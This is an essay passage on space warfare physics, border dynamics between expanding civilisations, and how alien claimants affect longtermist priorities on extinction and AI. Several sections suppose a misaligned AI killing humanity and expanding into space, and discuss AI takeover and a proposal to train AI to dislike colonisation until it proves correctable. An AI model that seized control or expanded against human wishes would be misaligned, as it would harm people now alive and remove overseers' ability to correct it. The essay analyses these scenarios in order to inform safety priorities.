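If the defenders could ruin 99% of the territory's value, even certain victory would be worth only a hundredth of V. But ruining that much is hard. A Sun-like star gives out enough energy in about a week to take apart a planet like Earth, so defenders could destroy planets and machinery fairly quickly. Dispersing the star itself would take tens of millions of years of its output, and the attackers could still collect the gas.

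A scorched-earth defence also fails to answer Torres's argument. Attackers who strike out of fear want to remove the danger, so they lose nothing if the defenders destroy their own territory. Such attackers have a reason to hold back only if a first strike would leave the danger in place, which depends on whether the defenders could survive it.

### What physics says about a first strike

In 2023 Sandberg said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on whether the target can move. A laser powered by a whole star could hit planets many light-years away and boil them off, because their future positions can be calculated. But attackers see a spacecraft only where it was years earlier, so if it changes course at random, they don't know where to aim. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, later described the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two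 civilisations that each control a galaxy and have reached the limits of technology. Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender has a strong advantage.

Wiblin considers lasers that deliver 10³⁵ watts from Andromeda to the Milky Way. At that power, the 10³² joules needed to blow Earth apart would arrive in about a millisecond by his figures, though he says a few microseconds. Nobody on Earth would have any warning, because light from the launch would arrive no sooner than the beam.

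The beam would have to stay narrow over 2.5 million light-years. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's analysis, rightly objects that mirrors 1,000 kilometres across could not manage this. By the standard formula for how light spreads, an infrared beam from such a mirror would be almost 60 million kilometres wide on arrival. To keep the beam as narrow as Earth, the attackers would need an array of mirrors about 4.5 million kilometres across, working precisely together. That is smaller than the critique claims, and might be possible for a civilisation that had enclosed its stars. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) also finds that most weapons fail at delivery over these distances, however much energy the attackers can extract.

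Attackers in Andromeda would struggle to hit a habitat in the Milky Way even with a perfect beam. They would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. In those five million years, a habitat that changed its speed by just one kilometre a second could end up 17 light-years from where they expected it. Spreading all 10³⁵ watts over a disc with that radius would deliver about 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth as strong as sunlight on Earth. They could instead sweep a narrow beam across the disc and destroy whatever it hit, but they would waste nearly all their energy on empty space.

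Missiles can steer towards a moving target as they approach, but they travel more slowly than light. The time between seeing a missile and being hit is

warning = distance in light-years × (1/*s* − 1) years

where *s* is again the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. A missile launched from Andromeda at 0.9c would give up to 280,000 years' warning, if the defenders could see the launch. If they first noticed it one light-hour away, they would have under seven minutes. They would therefore need sensors and lasers far outside the places they wanted to protect.

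Given enough warning, defenders only have to make a missile miss. The critique argues that this is harder than Millidge suggests, and estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram missile sideways at 25 metres a second would take about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating the same missile to 0.9c would take more than 10²⁶ joules, so the defenders would still need only about a millionth as much energy as the attackers. Invasion ships are easier to stop than missiles because they have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years.

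By these figures, defenders have the advantage if they are far away, mobile and well prepared. Torres's fears are more realistic for a young civilisation whose people all live on a few planets or around one star. Wiblin accepts that humanity is extremely vulnerable now, but thinks an attack in the next thousand years is unlikely because none has come in the past billion years. Sandberg expects attackers to have the advantage in orbit around a planet, where everything is close together, and thinks either side could have the advantage between neighbouring stars as travel improves.

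Another objection in the critique is that Millidge's answer follows partly from assuming that both sides are equally advanced. This assumption matters most at the border, where each civilisation has its newest and weakest settlements. If probes from both sides reach a galaxy at about the same time, neither side has had time to prepare, and they may well fight over it. A galaxy that one side has held for a hundred million years would be much harder to take.

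Sandberg worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas than about explosions. Attackers who know exactly how their enemy thinks may need only a message, whereas those who know very little have to destroy everything in the area. A message travels at the speed of light and takes almost no resources to send. It works only if someone receives it and acts on it, so a cautious civilisation might refuse to listen to its neighbours, which would also rule out trade.

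### Borders and trade

The shape of a border depends on who started first. If two civilisations start together and spread at the same speed, their border is a flat plane halfway between their origins. If one starts earlier, the border curves around the later one. Sandberg thinks flat borders between sides with nearly equal technology would discourage war. The grabby aliens model assumes that all frontiers move at the same speed, so it leaves out cases where a faster civilisation surrounds a slower one.

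If defenders have the advantage, Wiblin expects a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. Even an AI that wanted only to maximise paperclips would make more by using its own galaxy's matter and energy than by spending them on an invasion. The exceptions are civilisations that object to what their neighbours do. In Sandberg's example, a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering might fight to take resources from a neighbour whose people or animals suffer a great deal, even if it gained none for itself.

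How two sides feel about risk affects whether they can settle a dispute. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom notes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Civilisations with similar preferences should usually prefer a fair division to a war, even if they have a good chance of winning. An AI that valued every extra galaxy equally would be indifferent between Bostrom's two options. It would have reason to fight if war would leave it with more galaxies on average than a settlement, after accounting for the war's losses, and it would not need any extra gain to make up for the risk.

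Trade in raw materials makes little sense over these distances. Accelerating a kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, about 70% of the energy released by fusing a kilogram of hydrogen, and the cargo still has to stop at the other end. Sandberg therefore expects civilisations to trade information or services. These could be sent across political borders at the speed of light, so a civilisation might trade with partners its settlers would never reach.

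Trade is difficult because the two sides can't exchange goods at the same moment. If a civilisation sends a design to a partner ten million light-years away, it has to wait twenty million years to find out whether the partner will pay. It can't take the design back, and no court can enforce the deal. The two could trade in small instalments, but each round would take another twenty million years. Cosmic expansion would eventually cut off even signals between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together. For the same reason, Sandberg expects the universe to be very peaceful on the largest scales.

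### Would newcomers have to follow someone's rules?

Civilisations that share a border for billions of years might develop rules, and newcomers might have reasons to follow them. Bostrom considers such rules for the whole cosmos, and uses "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate it. The host could be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or one of many, and because we may be in a simulation. He is much less confident that other civilisations exist in the part of the universe we can see, which he says is arguably not likely.

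The members of a host might come to share norms by bargaining where they meet, or advanced societies might tend to develop similar values. Members might also predict one another's choices and adjust their own, which would allow some coordination without any contact.

Bostrom thinks newcomers would have selfish and moral reasons to respect these norms. The host might treat them better if they complied. Guests should also usually follow the rules of the house, even if the rules seem odd, and beings who understand far more than we do may know more about morality too. He therefore wants any superintelligence that humans build to be a good cosmic citizen. It would cooperate with others and not insist on deciding for itself how much its wishes count. The host might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each joule of energy, or give more votes to those who arrived first.

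One problem is that we don't know what the norms are. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence would be better than us at working them out, but it might find that there are none. The comparison with a guest also assumes that the place being entered belongs to someone, which is reasonable for settled territory but less so for an empty galaxy that no other civilisation has claimed. A host in a part of the universe we can never reach couldn't reward or punish us directly. It could respond only by predicting what we do and changing how it treats something else we care about, which is a much more speculative reason to obey.

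The selfish reason is stronger if the other civilisation is close enough to meet. An expanding civilisation can't be sure that it will never encounter a stronger one, and its treatment of weaker civilisations would be evidence of how it behaves when nobody can stop it. It might not be able to hide that evidence. Wiblin expects a civilisation that controls a galaxy to have telescopes that can map a planet like Earth from a neighbouring galaxy. Neighbours with such telescopes could watch what happened to the worlds the expanding civilisation had reached, and they would start to see this before its frontier reached them.

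## Should the prospect of other claimants change priorities on extinction and AI?

If humanity dies out before leaving the Solar System, other civilisations may settle the galaxies its descendants would have settled. In the simulation in Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, they would eventually take 64% of the space that probes from Earth would otherwise reach first. Many longtermists, who give great weight to how our choices affect the distant future, prioritise preventing extinction because it would end a future that might span billions of galaxies. If others would put most of those galaxies to good use, less would be lost through extinction, but the quality of whatever spreads from Earth would matter as much as before.

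### What extinction loses

Let *s* be the volume of space that Earth's descendants would gain, *v* the value of each unit of it under them, *a* its value under another civilisation, and *q* the share that others would otherwise take. If our descendants expand, the space is worth *sv*. If they don't, others fill the share *q* and the rest stays empty, so it is worth *sqa*. Our expansion adds the difference. Multiplying that by *p*, the chance that we survive long enough to expand, gives Finnveden's expression for the expected value of our future:

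s × p × (v − qa)

Raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × *s*(*v* − *qa*), which shrinks as *q* and *a* grow. Raising *v* by one unit adds *sp*, whether or not anyone else exists.

Suppose that *q* is 0.64 and that others would use the space half as well as we would. Then *v* − *qa* is *v* − 0.32*v*, so preventing extinction keeps 68% of the value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. Others might average half our value if, for example, half of them lose control of their AI and fill their space with nothing worthwhile, while the rest do as well as we hope to.

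The table gives the value of preventing extinction compared with an otherwise empty universe, for this share and for a higher estimate of 84%.

| Value of space under others | If others would take 64% | If others would take 84% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half as good as under us | 68% | 58% |
| Just as good | 36% | 16% |
| As bad as ours is good | 164% | 184% |

Changes of this size reorder priorities only when the options were already close. A project that started out a hundred times better than another would still be far ahead. Suppose we have a 50% chance of surviving to expand, and we can either raise that chance by one percentage point or make the resulting future 1% better. In an otherwise empty universe, the first project is worth twice as much as the second. With *q* at 64%, it is worth 1.36 times as much if others would use the space half as well as we would, and 0.72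 times as much if they would use it equally well.

*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) hosted a written debate on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the future. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that other civilisations could reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. That is right if they would take no more than 90% of the space we would otherwise settle and use it no better than we would. If they would take 84% of it and use it more than 1.19 times as well, our expansion would do more harm than good.

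Finnveden's expression also assumes that value grows in proportion to volume, which many people doubt. MacAskill imagines a large, very happy society that never leaves the Solar System. He finds it hard to believe that this society would have less than one part in 10²² of all possible value, even though our descendants could reach about 10²² stars. If a civilisation with a thousand galaxies is nearly as good as one with a million, others lose little when our descendants take some of their space. Our extinction would then lose almost as much value as it would if nobody else existed.

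### Why an unaligned AI is different

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the space to whoever came next, but an AI that killed everyone would probably expand into it, if it could keep itself going without people. Others could no longer use the space it took, so the term *qa* disappears. If the AI creates value *u* per unit of space, the loss compared with a good outcome is *s*(*v* − *u*), regardless of what others would have done.

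Let our own expansion be worth 1 and an unaligned AI's expansion 0. If expansion by others is worth half as much as ours and *q* is 64%, an extinction that leaves no successor is worth 0.32. Such an extinction therefore loses 0.68 of the value, while the AI loses all of it. The AI is worse because it takes space that other civilisations might have used well.

Riché (2025), in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, builds this into a small model. In his optimistic scenario, there is a 50% chance that an aligned AI, one that pursues good values, expands from Earth, a 25% chance that a misaligned one does, and a 25% chance that nothing does. If misaligned expansions are worthless, the average expansion from Earth is worth two-thirds as much as an aligned one. Riché assumes that if nothing expands from Earth, other civilisations would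 recover 75% of that average value, so the space would still be worth half as much as under an aligned AI.

The next table uses his assumptions to show the effect of moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, where an aligned expansion counts as 100 units.

| Shift in probability | Gain if nobody else would use the space | Gain if others recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| From no expansion to an average expansion | 0.67 | 0.17 |
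| From a misaligned expansion to none | 0 | 0.5 |
| From a misaligned expansion to an aligned one | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out how hard each change is to achieve, which Riché tries to account for separately. Preventing extinction loses three-quarters of its value, while aligning an AI that will expand anyway loses none.

The middle row is the most unusual, because keeping a worthless AI at home achieves nothing in an empty universe but is worth three times as much as preventing extinction if there are other claimants. Riché is therefore interested in what he calls Plan B, which is to train early AI systems to actively dislike colonising space, then remove the dislike if they turn out to accept correction. The dislike would have to take hold even if the rest of the training failed, and last as the AI improved itself. Riché thinks partial control over the AI might be enough, but nobody has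 shown this.

Plan B would also be a mistake if the AI's future had value of its own. MacAskill gave at least an 80% chance that many conscious AIs would exist after an AI takeover. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single AI with no consciousness and nothing that humans value. Even if MacAskill is right, conscious AIs might suffer, so we can't infer from their existence whether *u* is above or below zero.

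Another participant, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John, asked whether releasing a misaligned AI is much different from leaving the space to another civilisation. Riché replied that other civilisations have some chance of aligning their AI, whereas with a misaligned AI, alignment has already failed. The reply is sound if a reasonable share of those civilisations succeed. If almost all of them fail, *a* is close to *u*. When both are near zero, extinction without a successor is about as bad as an AI takeover, and the displacement argument is weak.

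The argument applies only to disasters that would leave no successor at all. A participant writing as finm put the chance of such an extinction this century well below 1%, because AI would probably survive a disaster it caused. MacAskill roughly estimated a 1–5% chance of reaching a point after which Earth never again produces a technological species. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main way this could happen. So the argument mostly lowers the priority of work on pandemics and nuclear war, and leaves most work on AI takeover as important as before.

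Riché speculates that some safety work could backfire. An early AI might be able to destroy humanity but not to survive afterwards, and stopping it could give a later, more capable AI the chance to kill everyone and expand. This argument covers only effects on the distant future. Stopping the early AI would also save the eight billion people now alive and give them more time to learn how to align the next one.

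### Would others really take most of the space?

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché separates the argument into two claims. The saturation hypothesis is that expanding civilisations will take most of the resources our descendants would have used, whether or not our descendants exist. The similarity hypothesis is that those civilisations would create about as much value per unit of resources as ours would.

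Riché's best guess for the saturation hypothesis is that others would recover 84% of the resources, and his conservative estimate is 64%. He took the conservative figure from an earlier model by Finnveden, and got the higher one by measuring areas on a graph from the Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier extension of the grabby aliens model. Both figures come from giving more weight to worlds with more civilisations in our position, as the self-indication assumption (SIA) and anthropic decision theory (ADT) do.

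Riché finds that the hypothesis mostly fails without this weighting, if we count only what our own actions directly cause. The share recovered is then below 50% on the Center on Long-Term Risk's model and below 1% on Finnveden's. A simple example shows why. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds:

- In the empty world, our descendants get 100 units of space that nobody else would ever use.
- In the crowded world, they get 5 units, all of which others would have taken.

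If we count only our own effects, we expect to gain 50 units from the empty world and 2.5 from the crowded one. Others would have recovered 2.5 of the 52.5, or about 5%. Now suppose the crowded world is so large that it contains 1,000 civilisations in exactly our position, all making the same choice, while the empty world has only ours. If we count the effects of all of them, the crowded world contributes 2,500 of the 2,550 units, so others would have recovered 98%. SIA also gives 98%.

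Riché argues that people who are unsure whether to count the choices of their copies should mostly act as if they do, because there may be so many copies that the larger stakes outweigh the doubt. But by this reasoning, people would act on whichever theory gives them the most influence, however unlikely it is, much like the presumptuous philosopher who always bets on the theory with the most observers.

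There may also be no other claimants. In a comment that Riché quotes, Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, the Center on Long-Term Risk's model puts the probability of that at about 85%. If we are alone, our descendants would also have the most space to themselves. Someone who accepts either view and counts only direct effects should therefore lower their estimate of the value of preventing extinction very little, even if a crowded universe remains quite possible.

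### Would their futures be as good as ours?

Riché guesses that other expanding civilisations would create 95–99% as much value per unit of resources as ours, and uses 90% to be cautious. Multiplying 84% by 90% gives the 75% in his model. He supports these high figures first with a principle of mediocrity, which says we should expect others to do about as well as us unless we have evidence that humanity is unusual. He adds that we can hardly predict what our own descendants will do with a galaxy, so any difference we notice between humans and others should change our expectations only slightly.

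He also argues in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* that the people who shape an expanding civilisation are far from a random sample of possible minds. They have won a series of contests in which the winner takes most of the prize:

- Kinds of life that produce expanding civilisations quickly take most of the space.
- The intelligent species that produces one has probably come to dominate its planet.
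- Rich regions and countries with advanced technology outcompete others.
- A few companies and individuals then have most of the influence over the AI that expands.

Riché suspects that these people would be social, able to learn from one another, and used to trade and science.

These contests plausibly make expanding civilisations similar in ability, but they are weaker evidence of similar values. A society can be good at science and trade without caring about anyone outside it, and whether a planet has the right size or chemistry is almost no evidence of how its inhabitants treat the weak. Riché acknowledges that he doesn't review the arguments against similarity there. Uncertainty also supports similarity only on average, since two futures we can't predict may have the same expected value even if one turns out wonderful and the other terrible.

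Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom Riché quotes, think we should prefer our own descendants to aliens. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human brains and culture, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share them. This is a good reason for anyone who wants the future to follow their own values, but a weaker one for an impartial person, who might regard the aliens' ideals as no less important than ours. The argument also depends on our descendants, or their AI, carrying out what humans would want on reflection.

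The evidence about compassion is mixed. Tomasik thinks another species would plausibly be less compassionate than we are, because humans value compassion highly and a random species would probably value something else more. He imagines chimpanzees or killer whales in our place, though bonobos might do better than us. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, points out that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and partly to animals. But humans have committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. With only one technological species to study, we can't tell which of these traits are typical.

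I would be easy to settle on *a* = *v* as the neutral assumption, but it is already a strong one.

### If expansion does more harm than good

Some people expect an expanding civilisation to create more suffering than anything that could make up for it. For them *v* is negative. If *a* is zero or positive, our expansion is plainly bad. If *a* is negative too, our expansion has the advantage of keeping others out, and it reduces the total harm when

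harm per unit under others ÷ harm per unit under us > 1/q

With *q* at 64%, our expansion reduces total harm only if others are more than 1.56 times as bad as we are. (Finnveden gives 1.4, which fits the rounder 70% in his opening summary.) If they are twice as bad, our expansion prevents 1.28 units of harm for every unit it causes. If they are equally bad, it adds about a third as much net harm as it would in an empty universe.

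It is unclear whether other civilisations would be worse in this sense, just as it is unclear whether they would be better in the ordinary one. Tomasik notes that computations modelled on human minds might contain more of what we recognise as suffering than alien computations would. He also worries that having more civilisations compete for the same space could be dangerous. Finnveden estimates that if Earth's descendants expand, about 1.7% of the space they can reach will eventually be reached by two or more civilisations instead of one. If most suffering comes from wars over such places, an extra expanding civilisation does harm even if it would treat its own territory well.

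Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the debate, starts from a related view but puts improving future lives ahead of preventing extinction. He sees no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, but thinks that if people will exist, their lives should go well. On this view, the main loss from extinction is the deaths of people now alive, which matters less than improving the lives of a vast future population. Other civilisations give him a further reason to care about the quality of the future, because our descendants could help, harm or replace them.

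### While the space waits

Even if others would eventually take the space, they might arrive billions of years later than our descendants. Riché guesses that the delay ranges from zero, at a border, to 40 billion years or more. Stars like the Sun would burn out in that time, while the smallest stars would hardly age. He lowers his estimate from 84% to about 79% to account for the delay. The correction is small because he thinks most usable energy may lie outside stars, in gas, dark matter or dark energy. Nobody knows how to use dark energy, and if most of the value comes from bright stars, the loss could be much larger.

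Earth might also replace us itself. Suppose there is a chance *e* that a later species on Earth builds an expanding civilisation, which creates value *b* per unit and takes the same space we would have. Extinction then loses

s × [v − eb − (1 − e)qa]

If *e* is 50% and *a* and *b* are each half of *v*, preventing extinction is worth 59% of its value in an otherwise empty universe with no successor, down from 68% if *e* is zero. Even without aliens, it is worth 75%. A successor that started a hundred million years later could still reach almost as much of the universe.

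In a passage Riché quotes, MacAskill says one could reasonably put the chance that another technological species would evolve at 90%. Mogensen is more doubtful, because evolution may not tend to produce cultures that accumulate technology over generations. If the steps from the surviving animals to technology are hard, the billion or so years Earth has left may not be enough.

### Shaping the future we have

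Tyler John's main objection in Tremlett's debate was that people alive now have some control over what humans do with the future but none over what aliens do. He also thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché answered that similarity concerns how good each future is on average, not how much control we have over it.

Both can be right, because work on quality also raises the value of survival. Suppose others would do as well as we would, with *q* at 64%, so our expansion adds 0.36. If we make our own future 10% better, our expansion adds 0.46, which is 28% more. In an empty universe the increase would be only 10%. MacAskill also argues that if we can improve our future, it makes little sense to assume that its value must equal everyone else's. We should ask how our prospects compare with those of a civilisation picked at random.

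Priorities also depend on how much difference further work can make. MacAskill expects governments to spend more on preventing extinction as the danger becomes clearer, because people will pay a great deal not to die. He calculates from the value US agencies place on a life that Americans should be willing to pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk that everyone in the country dies. Others in the debate doubted that a figure meant for small risks can be scaled up like this. MacAskill thinks an extra person could achieve more by working to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use than by working to prevent extinction, because hardly anyone will pay for the former.

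Mogensen worries that such work won't last. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo a change in values or institutions unless something locks it in. MacAskill thinks a lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct is that extinction is at least as likely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* says lock-in could happen when artificial general intelligence is developed, particularly if humans hand over control to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees the same moment as a chance to influence how Earth's descendants treat other civilisations. The AI's values and commitments might still be in force when it meets them, and people could try to design it to make conflict less likely.
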